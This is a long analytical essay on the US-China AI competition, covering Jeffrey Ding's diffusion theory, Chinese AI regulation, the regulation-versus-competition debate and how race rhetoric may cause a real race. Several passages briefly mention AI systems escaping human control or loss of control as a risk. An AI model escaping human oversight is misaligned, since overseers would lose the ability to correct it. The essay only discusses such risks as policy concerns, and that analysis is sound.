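David Kang of the University of Southern California thought that Japan had failed to catch up for simpler reasons. Its population was too small, and its people had grown comfortable. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answered that economic size and efficiency matter in combination, and that Japan came closer on both than China has. In the early 1990s Japan's GDP reached 71 percent of America's and its GDP per person about 85 percent, whereas China's GDP is now about 65 percent of America's. Ding's argument is stronger. Kang also understated Japan's population in the 1990s, putting it at about a third of America's when it was about half.

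But Kang noticed that Ding's book attributes 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to higher total factor productivity, meaning that the country got more output from the same labour and capital. That should have been difficult for a country that was bad at adopting technology. Ding replied that China's productivity is still far below America's, which is true but doesn't explain its growth. Part of the explanation may be that market reforms moved people from farms into factories, which raises productivity without any new technology. Even so, the figure is a reason to be wary of treating slow adoption as a lasting trait of the Chinese economy.

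### China's diffusion deficit

Ding made the case against China's strength in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Review of International Political Economy, 2024). He had already presented the main results to the USCC in February 2023, in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, and to the Senate committee that September.

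He sorted the indicators in the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups. He put the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies under innovation, and the strength of the links between businesses and universities under diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group. In his testimony, he added measures of how far businesses had adopted digital technology and how many universities could train AI engineers.

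| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average world rank on innovation indicators, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank on diffusion indicators, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| World rank for access to and use of information technology, 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
| Average rate of cloud computing adoption among firms, 2018 | less than half the US rate | over 85% |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |

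China ranked nearly level with the United States on innovation but about twenty places behind it on diffusion. Ding concluded that China was much less likely to sustain its rise than the usual assessments implied, and that the American lead should last.

Some of the gap comes from the choice of indicators. A country of 1.4 billion people will usually have three very good universities, so measures based only on top performers favour large countries. The United States shows the same pattern, ranking fifteen places lower on diffusion than on innovation. If that is roughly normal for a large country, about eighteen places of China's 33-place deficit need a special explanation. Averages of rankings are crude, and the true number could be quite different, but China would still be well behind.

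The number of universities with a paper at a leading conference is an odd measure of diffusion. Ding treats such a paper as a rough sign that a university can train AI engineers, but someone counting breakthroughs would look for the same papers. The figures on business measure diffusion more directly. He acknowledged that China had done very well with mobile payments and high-speed rail, but said its companies had been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial software, smart sensors and robots. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he also blamed regulation and a shortage of skills.

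China's education budget gave Ding another reason for doubt. In 2018 China spent a smaller share of its GDP on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share than any of them on research and development. The government also met its research targets more consistently than its education targets. But the education ministry approved an undergraduate AI degree in 2018, and universities across the country quickly adopted it. He said in 2023 that it was too early to judge such efforts.

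A bigger problem is that all of the figures in the table predate ChatGPT. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding wrote in August 2024 that China "ranks 83rd" in access to information technology, without mentioning that the ranking was seven years old. The figures are good evidence that China had been slow to adopt earlier digital technologies, and some evidence that it would be slow to adopt AI, but they don't show how quickly Chinese companies adopted AI after 2022.

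### Has China been catching up?

By 2025 other writers were using Ding's theory to reach conclusions less favorable to the United States. The Economist's *China and America are racing to develop the best AI* (2025) agreed that adoption matters more than invention, but noted that Ding's estimate used data from 2020 and judged the contest closer than many Americans believed. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) goes further, suggesting that China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI, having put it into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. The scholars Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire have also called China's approach "diffusion-forward" (*Q&A with Hao Chen*, Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia), a label that fits the AI+ Initiative.

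A government may want companies to adopt AI but fail to make them do it. Victor Seow, a Harvard historian who took part in the roundtable, warned that technical systems often look coherent from a distance but are uneven up close, and that people tend to overstate how well they work. He asked who decides what counts as successful adoption. His question applies to a state plan because officials who must report progress will find something to report even if adoption is going badly.

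The available figures on use favour China in some respects and the United States in others. Graylin reports that Doubao, the chatbot of the Chinese company ByteDance, has more than 100 million daily users, and that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. But Ding already thought China was strong in consumer applications, and download counts don't show whether anyone put the models to work, or in which country. An article in Foreign Affairs estimates that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Computing power is usually part of the case for American leadership in building models, but it also matters for diffusion, since companies need it every time a customer uses a model. However, it measures how much use a country's companies could support, not how much its businesses use AI.

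Ding told the South China Morning Post that what matters is which country can carry breakthroughs from its leading laboratories to small and medium-sized businesses in an inland province like Qinghai or a state like Iowa, where he grew up. None of the numbers above measures this. Finding out would require asking similar firms in both countries what they use AI for and whether it has made them more productive. Without such a survey, the claims that America is comfortably ahead and that China is years ahead are both guesses, though the older data support the first slightly better.

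Chinese progress on cheap models weakens one part of Ding's case. In his Senate testimony, he said China seemed to face a large "implementation gap" in making language models affordable for smaller businesses. DeepSeek has since let anyone use R1 commercially, and Graylin argues that open models like it cost less to deploy and let companies keep their data to themselves. If Ding is right that spreading AI's use matters more than inventing it first, R1's price and licence matter more than its test results.

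In his October 2025 reply to the roundtable, Ding still called the United States "well positioned" to win at diffusion, but he has become more worried about what Americans are doing with that position. In the South China Morning Post interview, he credited the Trump administration with recognizing, in its AI action plan, that slow adoption was holding the technology back. But he compared this to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death, and said the administration had done far more harm than good to the country's ability to spread AI over the coming decades.

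### A marathon

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding applied the theory to AGI. He wrote that American security officials imagine a sprint that will end within a few years, when one country introduces AGI. He proposed thinking of the race as a marathon instead, and said in an interview about the paper that it would last for decades and have no obvious finish line.

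If the contest is to invent AI first, a six-month lead could be decisive, so it makes sense to keep chips and ideas from the other side and to put money into the largest models. Six months hardly matters if the contest is to spread AI's use, which takes much longer. *The Innovation Fallacy* argues that no country managed to monopolize the foundational inventions of earlier industrial revolutions, and that the United States won't be able to cut China off from AI either. Ding would rather fund AI courses at community colleges, centres where small manufacturers can test new methods, and specialists who visit companies to help them adopt new technology. He doesn't oppose spending on elite research, but he thinks governments recommend it for every problem.

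Ding's argument undermines the urgency of the race narrative but keeps much of its rivalry. A country that falls behind in a marathon has years to recover, so its government has much less reason to take desperate risks. But Ding still wants the United States to outperform China, and he still calls the contest a race, so his work only partly supports those who think competition between the two countries is itself the danger.

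Ding's theory also changes what the evidence about China's aims implies. Critics of the race narrative were reassured that Beijing's plans focused on using AI throughout the economy. But if adoption decides who leads, those plans make China a more serious competitor than a secret AGI project would. An American who accepted the China scholars' account of Beijing could therefore become more worried, though about economic productivity decades later rather than superintelligence in 2027.

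Several later writers treat both inventing AI and spreading its use as important. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe at least five races between the two countries, including races to innovate, to put AI to use in the economy and to bring it into national security organizations. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes both a sprint to build the most advanced systems and a marathon to accumulate benefits, minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. These descriptions are reasonable, but they don't settle what a government should do when the two goals conflict, such as when it must choose between protecting a frontier model and letting many companies use it.

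### When being first would still matter

Ding told both the Senate committee and the USCC that his argument applied mainly to economic competition. He said analysts might be right to put innovation first when assessing military power, prestige and control of supply chains. Aschenbrenner's case for racing begins with military power, so Ding's history of steam engines and machine tools doesn't refute it.

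Diffusion also bears indirectly on military power. Ding pointed out that the first military to field an advanced system may be slow to adopt it throughout its branches and units. Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War supports this point more than he acknowledges. The coalition won with aircraft, tanks and sensors that its members had bought in large numbers and trained people to use, so its technological lead was a lead in adoption as well as invention. Some weapons, however, need hardly any diffusion. The United States used only two atomic bombs in 1945, but being first to build them mattered a great deal. Even so, its monopoly lasted only four years and didn't give it permanent dominance. If superintelligence produced weapons of that kind, diffusion across the economy wouldn't matter for a while, and the important question would be how long the leader could keep its monopoly.

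The harder objection is that AI might speed up its own adoption. In Ding's cases, new technology spread slowly because it needed people with the right skills, and training them took a generation. But AGI could do the work of the engineers who fit new technology into old businesses, and a country that ran millions of copies of it, as Amodei expects, would gain millions of engineers at once. The skills shortage central to Ding's theory would largely disappear. In the roundtable, Wei and Solingen asked whether AI was a special case because it replaces workers so fast that its self-replication might drive its diffusion. Ding didn't address this question in his reply.

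Skills were only one cause of the delay. Electrification also had to wait for turbines, power stations and rearranged factories. An AI could design such things quickly, but people would still have to pour the concrete, get the permits and persuade managers to change how they work. So self-spreading AI would probably need far less time than the four decades electrification took, but more than the year or two Aschenbrenner has in mind. No one knows how long it would take, and Ding's three industrial revolutions are little help in estimating it, because none involved a technology that could do research.

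Even very fast adoption wouldn't by itself make the first country the winner. A rival that copied the model six months later would get its own millions of engineers and no longer be held back by a lack of trained people. The advantage of being first depends on how hard it is to catch up, which *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats as one of the main uncertainties in AI strategy. If catching up is hard, it argues, diffusion still matters, but governments should put more effort into protecting the inputs and know-how that let advances build on one another. Writers in Lawfare think knowledge leaks too easily for the idea of a race to make sense. Aschenbrenner would agree that it leaks, which is why he wants to lock down the laboratories. He also argues that in an intelligence explosion the leader would improve so fast that whatever a rival stole a month earlier would already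 be out of date.

Ding and Aschenbrenner ultimately disagree about whether AI will resemble earlier technologies. Ding observes that people in every generation tend to think their own period is uniquely important, and that ours may not be so unprecedented. That is a fair reason for initial scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but three past revolutions are too few to rule one out. How quickly rivals catch up is more direct evidence, and R1 supports Ding here, since DeepSeek claimed to have matched o1 only four months after OpenAI first showed it. But Aschenbrenner's argument is about systems that can improve themselves, which o1 was not doing.

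## Would American AI rules have handed the lead to China?

If a lead of a few months could decide which country dominates the world, a safety law that delayed American laboratories by a few months would be reckless. American executives were making a milder version of this argument before Aschenbrenner did. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that rules might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", although he was also asking Congress to regulate AI. Opponents of California's SB 1047 raised the same concern in 2024.

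*Regulate or Compete*, a post on American AI policy, separates two questions that people combine when they argue that rules would hand China the lead: whether the risks of AI justify rules that may slow innovation, and whether the American lead is large enough to survive the delay. How much China slows down its own companies also matters.

Suppose that new rules made American progress 10 percent slower and left Chinese progress unchanged. The United States would then lose a little over one month of its lead each year. At that rate, a two-year lead would last twenty years and a four-month lead a little over three. If Chinese rules slowed Chinese laboratories by the same 10 percent, neither lead would shrink.

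### The reply of June 2023

Helen Toner of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, responded to the executives in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs article she wrote with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding. They argued that Chinese language models were years behind American ones, that Chinese companies lacked the chips to catch up quickly, and that Chinese developers already worked under much stricter rules than Americans did. They concluded that Congress could regulate AI without handing China the lead.

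Chinese researchers had told them the lag was at least two or three years. They also examined two models that had attracted attention abroad. WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in 2021, had ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that determine how a model processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3. But the academy had combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, with prerecorded demonstrations, and early users found that it made mistakes in basic mathematics and translation.

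Toner, Xiao and Ding added that Chinese teams relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting foreign research, so a slowdown elsewhere would probably slow China too. If so, American rules would be unlikely to give China the lead, because a country that depends on the leader's discoveries can't easily pass it. The argument is weaker for a law that delayed only the release of American products, because American researchers could still publish their methods and Chinese companies could release products based on them first.

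The evidence on chips came from Ding and Xiao's study of 26 large Chinese models, which appears in the notes to an episode of the technology podcast Your Undivided Attention. They found that 17 of the models used Nvidia's chips and only three used Chinese ones. One of those three, Huawei's PanGu-α, seemed to have had much less computing power than good practice required. On the podcast, Ding said that the American export controls of October 2022 covered only military users. The producers issued a correction, because exporters needed a licence to sell the most advanced chips to anyone in China, which made his case stronger than he had suggested. However, Chinese groups could still legally rent such chips from American cloud companies, as the Foreign Affairs article pointed out.

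Censorship also burdened Chinese developers. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that his country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Developers have only crude ways of controlling what a language model says, so a company that fears punishment will block harmless answers along with forbidden ones, making its product less useful.

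Toner, Xiao and Ding compared American fears with the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when officials based policy on Soviet advantages that didn't exist. The warning is fair, but Americans also underestimated the Soviet Union, which tested an atomic bomb in 1949, years before American intelligence expected it.

They told Congress that well-designed rules need not obstruct innovation, but they also counted China's rules as a serious handicap. Both claims can be true only if the Chinese rules were of a more damaging kind than the ones Congress might pass.

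### What Chinese developers had to do

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan traced the Chinese rules to 2017, when the Communist Party first became alarmed about algorithms choosing the news in ByteDance's apps. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, led the work on a regulation for recommendation algorithms, released in December 2021. It required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to manually adjust their lists of trending topics to suit the government's priorities. It also gave users the right to turn recommendations off. Officials added protections for food delivery workers after journalists and academics documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for them.

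The regulation also created a filing system that the CAC has used ever since. A company whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilize people had to disclose in a government registry how it trained the algorithm, on which datasets, and how it used the algorithm. It also had to complete a report assessing the algorithm's security. Some companies made more than five filings for one app. In the first meetings about these filings, CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technology that companies resorted to metaphors to explain it.

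In November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC and two ministries finished rules on "deep synthesis", which Tencent had promoted as a milder term for deepfakes. Companies had to label synthetic content that might mislead people, register users under their real names, prompt users to get consent from anyone whose personal information they were editing, and file with the registry.

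ChatGPT made these rules look inadequate, so the CAC published a draft on generative AI in April 2023. The draft made companies responsible for the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and required their models' output to be true and accurate. No developer could promise this, because language models learn from enormous amounts of text from the web and sometimes invent facts.

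Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The CAC and six other bodies issued a much softer version that July. Zhang (2024) compared the two texts in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research and development as well as products | Only services open to the public in China |
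| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate and objective | Companies must take appropriate measures |
| Illegal output | Companies must adjust the model within three months to prevent it | No deadline |
| Users who misuse a service | Companies must suspend or end their access | Companies may warn them or limit some functions |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |

The first article of the final text lists "the healthy development" of generative AI as a purpose ahead of national security (translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China*). But a company still had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launching a public service that could influence opinion. Zhang calls this a licence and says no other country required one.

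Toner, Xiao and Ding published their article in early June, when only the draft was available. The draft's strictest parts were gone within six weeks. They were still right that China regulated its developers more closely than the United States, where Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, but the difference had narrowed.

### Leniency where growth was at stake

Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, thinks that foreigners paid too much attention to what the Chinese rules forbade. She argues that Chinese officials and companies read a new law partly as a signal of what the leadership wants. A crackdown on China's technology companies from 2020 to 2022 had wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value. By softening the generative AI measures, the government told nervous investors that it now wanted growth. It also invests in AI companies, supplies them with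 data and buys their products, so it has mixed feelings about restraining them.

The way officials applied the rules supports her. The CAC approved services from 11 companies on 31 August 2023, two weeks after the measures took effect, and had approved more than 40 models and applications by the following January. Lawyers told Zhang that from late 2023 many companies needed only to register with a local CAC office. The Beijing Internet Court also helped in November 2023 by recognizing copyright in an image that someone had made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The judge said this would encourage people to use AI. The US Copyright Office had generally refused to grant such protection.

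Zhang concluded that China's lenient regulation could give its companies a short-term advantage over Western ones. European companies faced fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act, and American companies faced lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation.

This partly vindicates Schmidt, but the American burden in Zhang's comparison came mainly from private lawsuits, which have little to do with safety rules. She also regards leniency as dangerous. She argues that Chinese leaders would probably act decisively against an obvious threat, but that the harm from AI might become obvious only when it was too late to reverse.

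The approval system also delayed Chinese companies. Baidu offered Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but did not get permission to open it to everyone until the end of August, nine months after ChatGPT's public release. Ernie Bot's weaknesses may explain part of the delay. But the authorities also protected Baidu from competition by forbidding Tencent and Ant Group to offer ChatGPT, and Apple had to remove more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. It is hard to say whether Chinese companies lost more from censorship than they gained from protection.

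The disagreement between Zhang and the Foreign Affairs article is partly a matter of timing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel vulnerable. In 2021 the economy was growing fast and many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up in AI, so regulators could be strict. After ChatGPT's release they saw that it hadn't, just as growth was falling to 3.1 percent. If the pattern holds, China regulates most lightly when it is furthest behind, which is also when the United States can regulate with the least risk to its lead.

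### The lag after DeepSeek

Toner, Xiao and Ding claimed that China was two or three years behind in AI, but R1 put an end to that claim less than twenty months later. They had allowed that Chinese developers might "turn a corner", but told Congress that China did not seem poised to surge ahead. Chips proved less of an obstacle than they expected. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the 2022 controls had a modest effect because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. Writers in American Affairs, who consider China America's only peer competitor in AI, cite R1 as an example of how Chinese ability has surprised Americans.

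The Carnegie Endowment judged R1 comparable to the most advanced American models. By July 2025, however, it thought that the American controls might be affecting Chinese developers more than before, and that a shortage of high-end chips might delay R1's successor, R2.

DeepSeek built R1 in a country where chatbots needed official approval before the public could use them, so binding AI rules don't prevent a company from reaching the frontier. But the final Chinese measures exempted research, so R1 supports the case for regulation less than it might seem to. A law requiring American laboratories to test models before release might work in much the same way as the Chinese rules of 2023, but a law letting officials interrupt a training run would have no precedent in them.

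One reason to care who leads in AI is that widespread use of Chinese models could spread Chinese censorship. The Jamestown Foundation reports that these models can keep their political controls after foreign developers have adapted them for local use, and that some companies tried and failed to remove the bias from a DeepSeek model. This risk makes losing the lead worse, but it doesn't mean that a safety test is more likely to cause that loss.

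American officials mostly drew the opposite lesson from R1. A writer for Lawfare notes that in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House made "dominance in this global race" its primary goal and promised to cut red tape. Two months earlier, the House of Representatives had voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law.

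### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Advocates of regulation had to change their argument as the gap between American and Chinese models shrank. Toner, Xiao and Ding had argued that the United States was far enough ahead to regulate AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that abandoning rules is pointless because nobody can stay ahead for long, and cites a measure on which the performance gap fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

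So the case for regulation doesn't depend on China being behind, though the claim that regulation would do little to weaken the American position partly did. If the US led by two years, Congress could pass a clumsy law and correct it later. If it led by only a few months, as in the invented example above, even a modest slowdown could let China draw level within a few years. Abiri's point about short-lived leads doesn't answer this worry, because a country can still fall steadily behind even if it could never get permanently ahead.

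Abiri therefore also needs to show that good rules slow innovation very little. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and takes much of his evidence from environmental law. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This gives his argument some support, but the evidence comes from other industries. His claim that environmental standards created the electric car companies Tesla and BYD is too simple, since both also benefited from subsidies. A country's pollution standards also usually apply to every car sold there, including imports, whereas a rule on how American laboratories train their models would not apply to Chinese laboratories.

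Finally, he argues that racing without rules makes a country less secure even if it does go faster. He expects the main dangers to be cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, then biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. Deregulation would remove tools against each of them, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Some of these tools would help no matter which country built the best model. A company that refuses to synthesize a dangerous virus protects Americans whether the person ordering it used a Chinese model or an American one.

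But rapid diffusion also weakens the case for rules on American models alone. If Chinese companies match American abilities within months, an American safeguard may delay a danger by only those months, unless Chinese developers have safeguards too. The extra time could still be valuable, and would be much more so if China were regulating the same dangers.

### Safety or control of speech?

China's AI rules from 2021 to 2023 dealt mainly with what people could read and what AI systems could say, with some protections for workers and consumers. The Cyberspace Administration of China's audits of language models focused on answers to politically sensitive questions. A model that refused to discuss Tiananmen Square could pass even if it would help someone design a pathogen.

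The Chinese government's intentions are harder to read because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". When leaders called for AI to be *anquan* and controllable, they might have been thinking of accidents, hackers or political dissent. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found that concern about accidents had started among scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, who runs a major AI laboratory and has lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper on the risk of an intelligence explosion. He and his colleagues wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Two years later Andrew Yao joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. These scientists' views matter because the Chinese government consults academics on AI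 policy more readily than company executives.

Their concern seemed to reach the Party's top leaders in July 2024, at the Third Plenum, where the leadership sets economic and social policy for about five years. In the official English version of their decision, the leaders promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

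Sheehan bases his interpretation on where the sentence appears. It is in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and the prevention of biological risks, and the same subsection covers disaster relief. The leaders discussed online content elsewhere. Sheehan therefore thinks they had large-scale threats to the public in mind, and is confident that they weren't referring to censorship of generative AI. A specialist interviewed by the China Media Project read the sentence the same way, and said that no Party document at that level had referred to AI safety so directly before.

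The Party's own commentaries were less clear. Its official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but not catastrophic risks. The People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, then published an article calling for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. Sheehan concluded that the leaders meant to do something about serious risks, but that nobody outside could yet tell which risks or what they would do. He also thought they were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. At talks in Geneva that May, which stalled, the Americans had brought some of their most technical AI experts, while the Chinese had sent a delegation focused on foreign affairs.

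More signs of Chinese concern about AI risk followed R1. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reported that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had made safety promises much like those of Western companies. In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes as a pivotal moment for Chinese governance of advanced AI. That spring, Xi warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that by October the drafters of a Chinese roadmap for safety standards were worried about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models, two of the dangers that most concern American safety researchers.

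MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gathers many statements of this kind. In one, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences tells the UN Security Council that AI may cause human extinction. MIRI, an American institute that has long warned of the same thing, was looking for encouraging signs, so its collection can't show how typical such statements are. Promises and roadmaps also bind companies much less than the CAC's regulations do.

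Regulators' binding rules continued to focus on what the public sees. In March 2025 they ordered companies to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata, starting that September. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on human-like AI services. Labelling content does little to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon or escaping human control. But regulators were clearly willing to block AI services, since they forbade Tencent and Ant Group to offer ChatGPT. That is difficult to reconcile with Schmidt's picture of China.

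## How could talk of a race bring one about?

American officials who believe that China won't restrain its AI companies have a reason not to restrain their own. If Chinese officials notice, they may decide that restraint is too risky for China too, and the Americans' belief, which was wrong when they adopted it, would become true. Several critics thought this was the worst thing about the race narrative. The China scholars could therefore be right about Beijing in 2024 and out of date a few years later.

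One side declares that there is a race and adopts policies to win it. The other side sees those policies and responds by racing, which the first side takes as proof that it had been right. Any of these steps can fail. Politicians may talk about a race but spend nothing on it. A government that loses access to foreign chips may start making its own without wanting AGI any more than before.

| Step | Evidence that would show it | What else could explain that evidence |
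|---|---|---|
| Americans declare a race | Speeches and reports that describe one, in growing numbers | Chinese policy really has changed |
| The government adopts policies to win it | Officials' papers or testimony giving the race as their reason | Lobbying, or older military worries |
| China responds by racing | Chinese documents that cite American policy, followed by new money, chips and deadlines for AGI | China wanted AGI already |
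| Americans take the response as proof | Americans who cite Chinese actions but leave out the American policies that came before them | The actions reveal an aim that China has held for years |

The third step is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what China would have done if the Americans had not talked of a race. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who want to race usually claim China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, race talk does no harm of this kind. Only Chinese government records could settle this, so outsiders must rely on timing and on what Chinese officials say in public.

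If each of the last three steps had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the loop would be completed only about a third of the time, though it can still do damage if it stops halfway.

### The warning of 2018

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. The risks they named included cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They also asked what researchers could do about these risks, and which ways of describing the rush to build powerful AI might encourage cooperation.

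The distinction is useful because a false story can have real effects. A government that wrongly thinks it is behind may drop a safety rule or forbid its scientists from meeting the other side's. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of ethical guidelines for AI, took up this point, arguing that a race makes precautions and dialogue less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

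Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the race rhetoric also reflected real shifts in strategy, as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and countries such as China announced ambitious goals. American talk of a race was therefore partly a response to China's 2017 plan, and a Chinese official could probably name some earlier American provocation. The loop has no obvious beginning, which makes it hard to say who is to blame, but it could work the same way whoever started it.

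*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best paper award at its conference. A year later, *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, made a similar argument. It began with Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", a view it said had become common in the world's capitals. It argued that people who saw AI as an arms race were misjudging its risks and adding new ones.

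### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, which he posted as Deogin six weeks after *Situational Awareness* came out, Gideon Futerman used securitisation theory to explain how talk of a race could influence a government. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book. An issue is securitised when people accept it as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Someone with authority has to declare a threat to something people want to preserve, usually the state, and propose a way out. The people whose consent matters then have to agree. If they don't, ordinary politics continues.

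Futerman illustrates the theory with an imaginary coal plant near a border. Its pollution kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country, but nobody would expect that country to bomb it. If the first country instead fired a missile that killed five, its neighbour might well bomb the launch site. The number of deaths therefore doesn't determine what people treat as a security matter.

The example isn't clear-cut, because a missile is also evidence of hostile intent and a second one may follow, so the neighbour has a practical reason to treat the two cases differently. Futerman grants that material facts make some issues easier to securitise, but he thinks the declaration and its acceptance are decisive. Charlie Harrison, who commented on the post, thought military and economic incentives might matter as much or more.

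In macrosecuritisation, what must be protected is larger than a state, for example all of humanity. Nathan Sears, a political scientist, made this the subject of his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto. He wanted to know why great powers so often fail to act on threats to everyone, and examined ten cases:

- the international control of atomic energy
- the spread of nuclear weapons
- biological weapons
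- the hole in the ozone layer
- nuclear winter
- global warming
- the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons
- artificial intelligence
- the climate emergency
- the loss of biodiversity

In Futerman's summary, Sears found that the attempts failed when the great powers could not agree that humanity faced a threat more important than their other concerns. In each failure, an argument about national survival prevailed over one about human survival. After 1945, for example, the powers feared losing an arms race more than they feared the bomb. Futerman counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes.

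Sears died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35, the day after presenting his work at a conference there (*Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*), so he never applied his findings to the essays of 2024. According to the tribute *Nathan Sears*, he was already proposing a paper on superintelligence and great power politics.

The pattern Sears found is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the national narrative caused the failures. The successes came mostly where countries had little to lose. No army depended on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and industry could replace them. The non-proliferation treaty let the great powers keep their own nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous stock of them. Where a great power would have had to give up a real advantage, as with the atomic bomb, the attempt failed. Governments may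 talk about national survival because the stakes are high, in which case the stakes could explain both the talk and the failures. If AI is anything like as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects, it resembles the bomb much more than the ozone-damaging chemicals.

Other scholars have proposed different causes. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024), a study of nuclear weapons and climate change, found that policymakers in a world organized around states tend to "eternalize" threats to humanity, or treat them as permanent. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall asks how states came to adopt the bomb and then could not give it up. In their work on superintelligence, Rendall and colleagues think complacency is part of the answer. Because there has been no nuclear war so far, states behave as if deterrence will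 work forever. Persuading governments to stop talking about national survival would leave both obstacles in place.

### The charge against Aschenbrenner

Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner was doing what Sears had warned about, and he supported the charge partly by counting words. *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", Futerman found only one that clearly refers to the risk AGI poses to humanity and three that refer to an "existential race" with China. He did not classify the other three.

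The word counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Aschenbrenner could discuss a danger to everyone without using the word "humanity", and he gives a whole chapter to the problem of controlling superhuman AI. Anyone writing about guarding laboratories against spies is also likely to use the phrase "national security". Futerman did not count the same words in essays he approved of, so he had nothing to compare the numbers with. CSET's *Mainframes*, which analyses the way people frame AI, treats such language as a barometer of whether attitudes are becoming more competitive. Detecting that change would require measurements from more than one time, and no count of the words in an essay can show that an official acted on the essay.

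The passages that Futerman quotes are better evidence. Aschenbrenner's "AGI realism" has three principles: governments should treat superintelligence as a national security issue, the United States must stay ahead, and the people building it must not botch the job. Only the third could be about protecting humanity. He also says he worries most that China or another adversary might steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. Someone trying to unite governments against a common danger would have named the explosion itself as the threat. Futerman accepts that Aschenbrenner wants to protect the whole free world, and that Aschenbrenner probably believes this would protect everyone, but Futerman expects the policies to look the same as if Aschenbrenner cared only about America.

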